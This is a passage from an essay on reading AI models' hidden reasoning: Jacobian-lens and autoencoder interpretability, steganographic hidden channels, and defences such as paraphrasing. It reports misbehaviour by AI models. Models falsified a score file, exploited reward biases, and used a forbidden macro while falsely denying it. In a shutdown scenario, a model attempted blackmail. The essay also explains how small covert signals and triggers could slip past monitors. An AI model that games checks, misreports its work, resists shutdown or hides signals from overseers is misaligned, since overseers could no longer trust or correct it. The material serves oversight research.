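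Deliberately withholding something may work differently. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, suggested a test in which Claude reads a passage that implies a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. Claude is then told either to name the concept (France) or to name anything else of the same kind. The researchers report that deleting "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude fail to avoid it about five times as often. The model apparently had to represent the word in readable form to avoid saying it.

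Claude also has trouble clearing its J-space on request. When Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept still appeared among the top five readings at some point in nearly every trial. Both findings are encouraging for detecting concealment, but the tests used simple instructions, and neither involved a model that had something to gain from hiding or had practised it.

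### Concealed aims in models trained to misbehave

In some tests, Anthropic used models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Anthropic gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, including one for a function that checks credit-card numbers, and made it begin each reply with "I". The readings at that word included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". Almost none of these words appeared in the readings from an otherwise similar model without the training.

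Another model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 readings even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. The words never appeared in the comparison model's readings, and the logit lens did not detect them in the trained model.

It is less clear that these words reveal an intention. They already appeared in the cheating model after it had read documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. Nanda was very impressed by the result for the second model, but cautions that training a model on a narrow subject can make it represent that subject all the time. A system whose bad aim came from ordinary training might produce a much weaker signal.

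Production models offer some evidence that doesn't depend on such training. During a check before release, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to, and "manipulation" appeared in its J-space as it typed the false figures. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 found out that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Before it had written anything, "leverage", "blackmail", "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 when the researchers deleted the words related to testing. The deletion also reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71 to 3 per cent. Nanda suspects that this explains part of the increase in blackmail, because it affected the model's later reasoning.

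In most of these cases, the researchers knew what they were looking for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests how much this helps. It tests how well J-lens readings at the start of a reply predict whether a model built to study unspoken awareness of being tested will produce a particular marker. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random reply with the marker above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic's version of the reading, which used a shorter word list, missed most of the useful information in the activations, with a median score of 0.531 over four sets of prompts. A longer list raised the median to 0.717, with scores on individual sets ranging from 0.516 to 0.821.

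Even a good list contains only single tokens, because the lens has no vector for a concept that takes several. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and an idea with no short name may not show up at all. What the lens can show therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. Nanda's team found single tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has many dense Chinese tokens. They suspect English-based models have the same concept but no single token for it that the lens could show.

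The readings also don't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Owner", "keys" and "hide" could describe a robot hiding the owner's keys or an owner hiding them from a burglar. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) sets out to test whether the J-space itself records who does what to whom, a question Gurnee and colleagues left open.

### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

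The researchers let the model work on each of ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random point, and asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. To produce the answers, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task in its own words. They then trained the model to give those answers without seeing the principles. The training never rewarded or corrected what the model did in the task itself.

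In the tests that followed, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test put it in the position of an agent that had failed to find a software bug, planted one and now had to report its progress. Its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (a full admission) to 1 (an outright lie). In role-plays whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its J-space before it began to answer.

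Nanda considers this "not much evidence" for the paper's main claims, since several theories of how language models work could have inspired the same experiment. That seems right about the improvement alone, because practice in talking about honesty could make a model more honest for many reasons. The follow-up is stronger evidence, because deleting the vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the trained model's score on the planted-bug test back up to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25. The result was less clear in the role-plays, where a similar deletion raised the trained model's score only to 0.23 and also made the untrained model more deceptive.

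The result is both promising and worrying for oversight, because training that can put honest words into the J-space might also be able to remove suspicious ones.

### Replications and other kinds of model

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B and consider its core claims replicated. Their results are more mixed, and are weakest on reasoning and planning. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which they think may be because they made errors or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step, so they could not show that the model was taking two steps. They attribute this to the questions being too easy, since a model may directly link pairs such as France and Paris.

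Erik Hoel, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, objects to the J-space method, mainly as a measure of consciousness. Two of his complaints also apply to using it to read plans. As *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* summarises them, the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and Anthropic decided where the workspace layers begin and end after seeing the data. Gurnee and colleagues concede both points. The first is mildly reassuring, because a structure that two methods find is less likely to be an artefact of either. The second is a practical problem for anyone who monitors a new model and has to decide which layers to read.

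The right layers vary between models. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compares nine models that handle both images and text, and finds that the J-lens vectors change from layer to layer in a different pattern in Gemma than in Qwen or DeepSeek.

Looped transformers are harder to read. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found a workspace in both of the looped models it tested, but the standard lens could not read it properly. One of the models, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. A lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation during the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful words from the second loop onwards. If Astra is looped, as reported, this failure may already matter for a leading model.

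Ouro also shows how developers might make a readable format less dependent on chance. Its training required the state at the end of every loop to predict the next word. Wang and Reid found these states much easier to decode than the state one layer earlier, and each loop rebuilt its working concepts from the word-like state left by the previous loop. This is closer to a required representation than anything in Claude, though the training rewards only good next-word predictions, not a full account of the model's reasoning.

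Nothing in an ordinary transformer forces reasoning to pass through the J-space. Every later layer can also read the rest of the residual stream, which holds at least nine-tenths of the variance. Dehaene and Naccache find it striking that a workspace emerged in training without anyone building it in, and suggest that it may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thought. If so, more capable models will probably have one too, but it need not consist of words. Gurnee and colleagues expect that models able to generate images could develop a partly visual workspace, and Nanda warns that models trained heavily to reason in activations may drift away from directions that match human language.

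Another invited commentary, by Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, distinguishes the J-space from any workspace the model actually has, which the J-space may only approximate. Butlin and colleagues also doubt that the evidence yet shows a single workspace rather than a collection of readable representations that work by separate mechanisms. If it is only a collection, a model could develop a new kind of reasoning outside it.

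The Jacobian lens would be poorly suited to detecting a format that a model used only in rare circumstances, such as when it had a chance to escape supervision. According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averaging favours patterns whose effects stay consistent across tokens and texts. A rarely used format would contribute almost nothing to an average over a thousand ordinary texts.

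## How a representation can carry information its reader does not see

A person can read the words or pictures that a plan passes through and still miss the plan. Under the shared-meaning premise, the system uses a representation in the sense its reader understands. The usual objection is that one sentence or picture can carry two messages, one meant for the reader and another that only the system uses. The household robot could draw every movement before making it and still use the drawing to pass its controller information that the owner does not see.

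### Choices that the apparent meaning leaves open

There are usually many ways to say the same thing, and every free choice of wording leaves room for extra information. A hidden channel is information in a representation that the system uses and the reader does not see. Its capacity depends on how many choices stay open once the apparent meaning is settled. If N versions look equivalent to the reader but the system can tell them apart, the choice among them can carry up to

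C = log₂ N bits

The same idea refines the information limit that applied to the coloured cards. Let M be the apparent meaning, which the reader works out from the representation R. The information that R gives about the internal state S then splits into two parts:

I(S;R) = I(S;M) + I(S;R|M)

The reader gets the information in the meaning M of a representation R. The rest of the information in R is the hidden channel, which cannot exceed H(R|M), the uncertainty about the exact words or pixels that remains for someone who already knows the meaning. The data-processing inequality limits only the total, so it would still hold if everything important were in the hidden channel.

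Suppose a writer can choose between two equally natural words once every ten tokens. A 500-token text then contains 50 such choices, which can encode 50 bits without changing the text's apparent meaning. That is enough to identify one item in a list of about a quadrillion (10^15).

Real text probably leaves more room than this. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, estimated how unpredictable a small chatbot's answers were to someone who knew the question. An average answer to a general request had 783 bits of unpredictability in about 1,270 characters, and an average answer to a mathematics question had 521 bits in about 810 characters. These figures are upper limits on how much hidden information an answer could carry, because they also count choices that change the meaning. At the first rate, and with four characters to a token, a 500-token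 answer would have about 1,230 bits, so the 50 bits in the example are about 4 per cent of that.

Pictures leave far more room for hidden information. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each usually between 0 and 255. Changing the lowest-order bit of a value, which might turn 200 into 201, makes no visible difference. The image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 of these bits, enough for about 98,000 letters at one byte each, or the text of a short novel. If the robot drew one such picture for each second of the coming minute, the strip could hold about 47 million bits that its owner could not see.

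A system would rarely get the full capacity. Noise between the writer and the user of a representation makes some versions impossible to tell apart. A choice also carries less information when one option is more common than the other. If ordinary writers pick one of two words nine times in ten, and the system matches that frequency, each choice carries 0.47 bits instead of one.

### Why one bit can be enough

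Capacity matters most when a message has to contain the whole plan. If the receiver already has the plan, the message only needs to indicate when to start or which version to use. In April 1775, a church sexton in Boston hung two lanterns in the steeple to signal that British troops were leaving by water. One lantern would have meant by land. The signal carried only one bit, which was enough because the people watching had agreed beforehand what each signal meant and how to respond.

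A plan fixed in a network's weights could work the same way. The strict household robot loses its activations after each drawing, but its weights stay the same. One bit in the drawing could record whether the owner had been watching, and the planner's stored routine for hiding keys could depend on that bit a minute later. Picking one of a million stored routines would take 20 bits, well within the 50 available in a page of text.

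Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to encode an intermediate result in text that did not state it. The result had only 18 possible values, or little more than four bits of information. With this encoded result, the model's answers matched the user's political views 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when it had to answer directly.

A hidden signal works only if the system that writes it and the system that reads it share a convention for what it means. A controller trained separately on ordinary pictures, like the one in 1X's robot, is unlikely to have learned to treat a faint variation as a signal. A planner that reads its own earlier drawings is more likely to share the convention, because the same weights write and interpret the signal.

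A channel that carries only a hundredth of a bit per drawing could still deliver up to 14 bits in a day at one drawing a minute. A limit on capacity can therefore rule out a long hidden calculation much more easily than it can rule out a trigger.

### Photographs stored in maps

A network can encode information where people do not see it, even if it has no aim to deceive them. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes the best-known case. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, and CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image.

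Chu and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Training rewarded them for two things. Their output had to pass for real maps and photographs when two further networks judged it, and a round trip had to return the original image. The second requirement took the form of a penalty:

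penalty = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the double bars measure how much the returned image differs from the original. F was meant to record the content of each photograph using ordinary map features, such as roads and the outlines of buildings. But a map cannot record everything in a photograph, so many photographs with different roof colours or trees in different places fit the same map.

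The round trip nevertheless returned almost identical photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet G restored every dot. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in the apparently blank parts of the map, they found a fine pattern of variation.

They then damaged the maps to find out where the detail was. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards some fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than in the visible map.

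The pattern encoded the photograph in an orderly way. Chu and colleagues added a tree to a field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. Each change extended well beyond the tree's location, but the part near the tree was enough for G to reproduce the tree.

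The training did not explicitly reward secrecy. The judging networks penalised maps that looked wrong, and the round-trip penalty rose when detail was lost, so a pattern too faint to spoil the map kept both penalties low. The two networks also adapted to each other. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make G produce a chosen photograph.

CycleGAN shows that when training adjusts a picture to suit the network that uses it next, the picture can carry information its reader does not see. Sheffield and colleagues' standard for readable steps forbids this kind of training. CycleGAN stored facts about a photograph and took no actions, so it does not show that a plan would be carried in the same way. Natural language autoencoders train on a similar round trip, with text in place of the map.

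### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models are closer to a required representation, because their designers meant every decision to pass through readable terms. In a model that identifies birds, one network scores a photograph for named concepts, such as black wings or medium size. A second network receives only those scores and names the species. A person can read the scores to see why the model chose that species, and correct any that are wrong.

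The scores often carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Scores of 0.93 and 0.97 both mean that the wings are black, but the second network can respond to them differently. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model's score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, because the team helps the model classify the person as male.

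Leakage tends to arise when the list of concepts leaves out something the model needs. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. Training can cause the score for aggressiveness to encode that information as well. A doctor who corrects the score would then unknowingly also change the model's information about whether the cancer has spread.

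Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing what a concept's score reveals about the final answer with what the concept itself reveals:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

In this formula, ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true value, y is the correct answer and H(y) is the uncertainty about that answer. A result of zero means the score contains no more information about the answer than the concept does. A second measure makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts.

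Ordinary tests of accuracy can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on pictures of simple solid shapes, and both got every concept and every final answer right. The researchers then replaced each model's concept scores with the true values of the concepts, which should not reduce the accuracy of a model that uses the concepts as named. One model was as accurate as the true values allowed, but the other fell 67 percentage points short because its second network depended on the extra information in the scores. Similar pairs on two other datasets differed by 30 and 14 points. Putting more weight on concept accuracy in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

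*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports newer measurements, from one training run of each design, that show how a low leakage score can mislead. On the measure above, a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two designs that use a longer list of numbers for each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from the concepts. A system that can bypass its representation can predict the answer without carrying extra information in it, so a developer who tested only for leakage could choose the design with the bypass.

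Some researchers defend leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to them is often too inaccurate to use. With only 22 concepts, a model with very little leakage identified the right bird species 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts reached 73.3 per cent, and its concept scores were almost as accurate as the first model's.

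Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it supplies information the named concepts miss and leaves each concept's own effect separate, so correcting a concept still works as intended. The more accurate model seemed to meet this standard after suitable training. It improved when people corrected its concepts. Of the five inputs it weighted most heavily for each species, an average of 4.3 were also in the less leaky model's top five, about the same overlap as between two training runs of the less leaky design.

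That is a good argument for a tool whose users mainly want correct answers, but it does not help anyone who needs a guarantee. The extra 26 points of accuracy depended on numbers nobody could read, and sensible use of the named concepts does not limit what those numbers contain.

### The prisoners' problem and a test for hidden information

The theory of hidden messages began with a case of deliberate deception, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter and will stop the correspondence if anything looks suspicious, so they have to plan in letters that seem innocent. In the argument about readable AI, the letters correspond to the representation the system is required to produce, and the warden to its reader.

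Later theorists defined concealment as perfect when letters that carry a hidden message have exactly the same probability distribution as innocent letters, so that no one can tell them apart by examining the letters alone. Applying this definition requires knowing what innocent letters look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for AI reasoning, because one would first have to know which samples of a model's reasoning were innocent.

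They propose comparing what different readers can do with the text. One reader, the receiver, may know the code, and can be the same model that wrote the text. The other, the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. Both attempt the same task, with and without the text:

usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's usable information − sentinel's usable information

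Suppose the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel gains 10, so the gap is 30 points. That is three-quarters of the receiver's gain, which means the sentinel could not use three-quarters of the useful information.

Unlike the data-processing inequality, this definition takes the reader into account. If the household robot secretly swapped its pictures of cats and flour bins, the drawings would help the controller, but not the owner, predict where the keys were going, so the gap would be large. The definition also measures how useful the information is rather than how much of it there is, so one bit that decides whether a plan goes ahead can produce a larger gap than thousands of irrelevant bits.

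The gap also distinguishes hidden information from unstated information. Anwar and colleagues studied a model that summarised loan applications in a warmer or colder tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without mentioning nationality. An untrained model could predict the loan decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, about 88 per cent of the time, so there was no positive gap. By this definition nothing was hidden, although a loan officer skimming one summary might easily miss the pattern. A developer who wants people to understand a representation should therefore measure the gap against people, or against models that read about as well as people do.

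A small gap between the receiver and the sentinel is reassuring only for the task and period tested. A text can contain no hidden information about the answer to a sum but a lot about whether the model thinks it is being tested. If the receiver stores a signal and acts on it a month later, a test today may show no benefit. A receiver could also do badly on purpose to make the gap look smaller. A large gap can also mislead, because the sentinel may be less able than the receiver, which is why Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels.

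Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* that models readily learn to hide a given message in ordinary text. They can also learn to reason inside innocent-looking text, but this is much harder. That difficulty offers some protection against a plan that the system must work out as it goes along, but little against one already settled, because a trigger to carry it out is only a message and requires no hidden reasoning.

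### Narrower formats

The most direct reply to the encoding objection is to leave the system fewer choices. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that concept scores leave many choices because ordinary training checks that a score contains the concept, but not that it contains nothing else. Rounding each score to yes or no before the second network receives it removes all intermediate values. When Parisini and colleagues rounded the scores and also trained the two networks separately, both of their measures of leakage were close to zero.

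Separate training is important to that result. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code. A list of 22 concept scores can therefore covertly encode the whole answer if training lets the scores stop measuring the concepts they are named after. Rounding limits how much information each score can carry, while training the second network on true concept values keeps each score tied to its named concept.

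A similar limit applies to text. One of Jackson's four-kilobit registers holds about 125 tokens. With one free binary choice every ten tokens, it can carry 12 hidden bits. A format that allowed only one wording for each plan would reduce H(R|M) to zero.

A system that has to describe its plan accurately and completely could still choose which plan to write down. Suppose a robot has to tidy five rooms and its owner does not care about the order. There are 120 possible orders, so the robot's choice of order could carry almost seven bits of hidden information. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order in advance, but every such rule makes the robot less able to adapt, and they would need a rule for every choice the owner does not care about.

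Narrow formats can also reduce accuracy, as the less leaky bird model showed. If a format leaves out information the system needs, training that rewards good results also rewards any way of encoding that information in parts of the format labelled as something else.

### Rewording by another model

Developers can have another model rewrite a system's text before the system continues, instead of restricting what the system can write. In 2022, Hoagy proposed using a paraphraser this way to break codes that depend on exact wording.

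Roger and Greenblatt tested how well rewording removes hidden information, using codes they built themselves. A program hid a random string of bits in an answer, a second model reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. The rewording model had to be weaker than the one that wrote the answer, so that it was unlikely to understand the code and preserve it. After rewording, an answer almost always carried less than two hidden bits, or about three bits per kilobyte of text. Rewording barely reduced the quality of answers to mathematics questions, but it reduced the quality of answers to general requests by about 8 per cent.

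At that rate, a 500-token text of about two kilobytes could carry six hidden bits, and a 20,000-token chain of thought could carry about 240. Rewording is a strong defence against long hidden calculations, because working out an elaborate plan with so few bits would be very slow, but six bits are more than enough for a trigger.

The figure is also an average. Some tests used 30-bit messages, and Roger and Greenblatt's estimation method would count a message that arrived intact one time in fifteen, and was otherwise lost, as a little under two bits per answer. As with the coloured cards, the chance of a single success matters more than the average.

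Rewording cannot remove information hidden in choices that the rewording model cannot remake. If an answer depends on a well-chosen example, a weaker model may not be able to find another that works as well. In computer code, it may not know whether it can safely swap two steps, so it has to leave them in order. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising text that is hard to reword. They also warn that rewording could fail as a defence if the best available model becomes far more capable than the best model that developers can trust not to understand the hidden encoding.

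Compressing or redrawing a picture is the equivalent of rewording a text. The JPEG result shows that compression can work very well against a code that a network learned without it. If the network were trained with compression, it might learn a more robust code.

Rewording can also test whether a model's performance depends on information hidden in its wording. If it does, performance should fall when the wording changes. As of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading company to have reported checking its models for encoded reasoning, according to Anwar and colleagues. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes the company's early experiment. Researchers took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning by an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model reword them. They then trained one copy of the underlying model on the originals and another on the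 reworded versions. The two copies were almost equally accurate on new problems.

The experiment's author roughly estimated from the small difference that encoding accounted for at most 7 percentage points of accuracy, while written reasoning as a whole accounted for more than 50. The estimate assumes that rewording broke at least a fifth of any connection between the wording and the later steps. The author also thought a model might encode information in the meaning of its text, which rewording would leave intact.

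Anwar and colleagues raise further doubts about the method. A copy of the model might not learn a code from a limited number of examples, so the two copies could perform equally well even if the original reasoning contained a code. Rewording might also remove honest steps, which could make the reworded version worse even if the original hid nothing. The result is reasonable evidence that one model in 2025 did not depend on exact wording in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about models from late 2026, some of which have far more control over what they write.

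Rewording may be more useful when it exposes a code than when it erases one. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite reasoning so that an outsider could use it as well as the original model could, without changing the original model's answers. On a simple task of tracking a coin through several flips, this almost closed the gap between the two, mostly because the outsider could use more of the reasoning. The training needed a model that already used the code and a task on which the code made a measurable difference, so it would not help with a signal that nobody had thought to test for.

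### Recovering the reasoning from activations

If a model reasons in ordinary concepts and converts them into code only when it writes, its activations before the conversion may show the meaning much more plainly than the text does. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model that they had trained to reason in a simple cipher and answer in plain English.

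Fang and Marks gave the model 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. They used the logit lens to read off the most likely word at each layer. In the middle and later layers, this was often the English version of the enciphered word that the model was about to write. They kept only the high-confidence readings and used a small model to turn them into readable paragraphs. These paragraphs matched much of the original reasoning, although the method used no knowledge of the cipher.

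This is encouraging because it does not depend on guessing the code. It also fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that silent reasoning often passes through word-like activations. But the cipher was an easy case because the model had learned to reason in English first. Light additional training then taught it to write in cipher, which probably left most of its internal processing in English. Fang and Marks expect that a code that emerged during reinforcement learning could be more complicated, and that the activations behind it might correspond less closely to English.

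The lens is also only a side read-out, so nothing forces the model to use a code that the lens can read. A good record of decoding only makes it less likely that a code will go unnoticed.

A trigger would be hard to interpret even if the lens decoded it correctly. The lens might show a word such as "yes" or "now" as the robot finished a drawing, but the routine that followed would still be in the weights, and the owner could not tell from the word alone that it had anything to do with the keys.

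## Translating activations into text and back

A lens that decodes activations one word at a time leaves the reader to work out how the words fit together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces whole sentences instead, and a second model tries to rebuild the original activation from those sentences alone. This is the closest any method has come so far to testing whether ordinary language can express a model's internal state.

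*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Roger and Greenblatt outlined a similar design in 2023, and Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (March 2026).

### The two models and how they train

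An NLA reads the activations of a target model, whose weights stay fixed. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the verbalizer's text and estimates the activation. For the Claude models, that layer was usually about two-thirds of the way up the network.

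Training adjusts both models to bring the estimate close to the original:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the text and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always answered with the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and using the text cuts it to 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

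The loss compares two lists of numbers, the original activation and the one rebuilt from the text. Training therefore doesn't favour a true sentence over a false one, or a sentence over gibberish, if both rebuild the activation equally well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the starting point of training to keep the text readable.

Training begins with supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of ordinary text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. Claude never saw the activations, so its lists are guesses based on the snippets. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

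The next stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes descriptions, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and training makes descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely. The reconstructor also learns from these attempts. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting far from the style of its first examples. The finished NLAs for Claude reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

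### What the text revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. When they added the difference at high enough strength, the model dropped the rabbit and usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked in about half of attempts, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The text therefore reflected something that influenced the rhyme. But the researchers added to the original activation rather than replacing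 it, so the model still had everything the text had left out.

A training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview shows something closer to a concealed plan. The model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one and added a line to its script saying it had not. The NLA's text described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, though the model's own writing never mentioned a grader.

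The researchers also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each reply and counted the reply as showing awareness if the NLA's text for any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5 per cent of replies showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26 per cent for one popular set of programming problems and under 1 per cent for real conversations.

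Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal of being tested and fell when they weakened it. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven evaluations that they rewrote to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, so these checks do not show that the model believed it was being tested. The objection is right, but a developer who only wants to know whether a model can tell tests from real use may not need to know whether it believed it was being tested.

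In the staged blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers had sampled few of the reply's several thousand tokens, but the NLA's text showed no sign of the suspicion even for tokens right beside the sentence where the model voiced it. An NLA can therefore miss something that the model is openly writing at the time.

The audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim, the same model whose J-lens readings had included "reward" and "bias". Its training data included a fake research paper listing 52 supposed biases of the systems that score chatbots, and further training taught it to exploit 47 of them. Another AI agent then had to find the single motive behind habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. When the agent had no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA and in under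 3 per cent with other tools.

That is an improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The result also depended on knowing which layer to read. The researchers chose one just below the middle of the network because earlier work on the same model had found the relevant signal there. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way up produced text that mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them.

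### Garbled text, invented details and cost

Before Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the supervised start, some of their runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. They expect that enough further training would eventually turn any NLA's text into a code, though they have not seen this in a run with a supervised start. To look for a hidden channel, they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording carried little of the information.

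Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in an artificial setting with small models, where the experimenter knows exactly what each activation contains. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording. A sentence might give the wrong value for a fact, but the reconstructor had learned what that wrong value stood for.

Even readable text contains many invented details. The text for the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a worse example. In the source passage, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's text gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Gellell, then called him Tracy Ellzell.

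Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that the source passage contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 per cent of the NLAs' claims. When they trained three NLAs themselves, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected this share to fall on Claude, but found that it stayed roughly constant.

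Even so, a separate model that saw only the text from the released NLAs could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options about 97 to 99 per cent of the time. A reader can learn a lot about the general subject from an NLA and still be misled about nearly every detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens.

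Themes are less helpful for following a silent calculation. Another group of researchers tested the released NLAs on competition mathematics that the models had to answer without written working. Google's Gemma 3 27B got 763 problems wrong, and the NLA's text gave a reasonably clear account of the mistake in only two. One problem was to find the smallest n for which neither 2ⁿ + 1 nor 2ⁿ − 1 is prime. Gemma answered 561 instead of 6, and the text referred to Carmichael numbers, an unrelated class whose smallest member is 561. A stronger model could easily guess this mistake from the question and answer alone, so the NLA may have done the same.

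Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a secret trigger planted in training that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to name its trigger even though other tools can detect it in the activations, and an NLA that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation.

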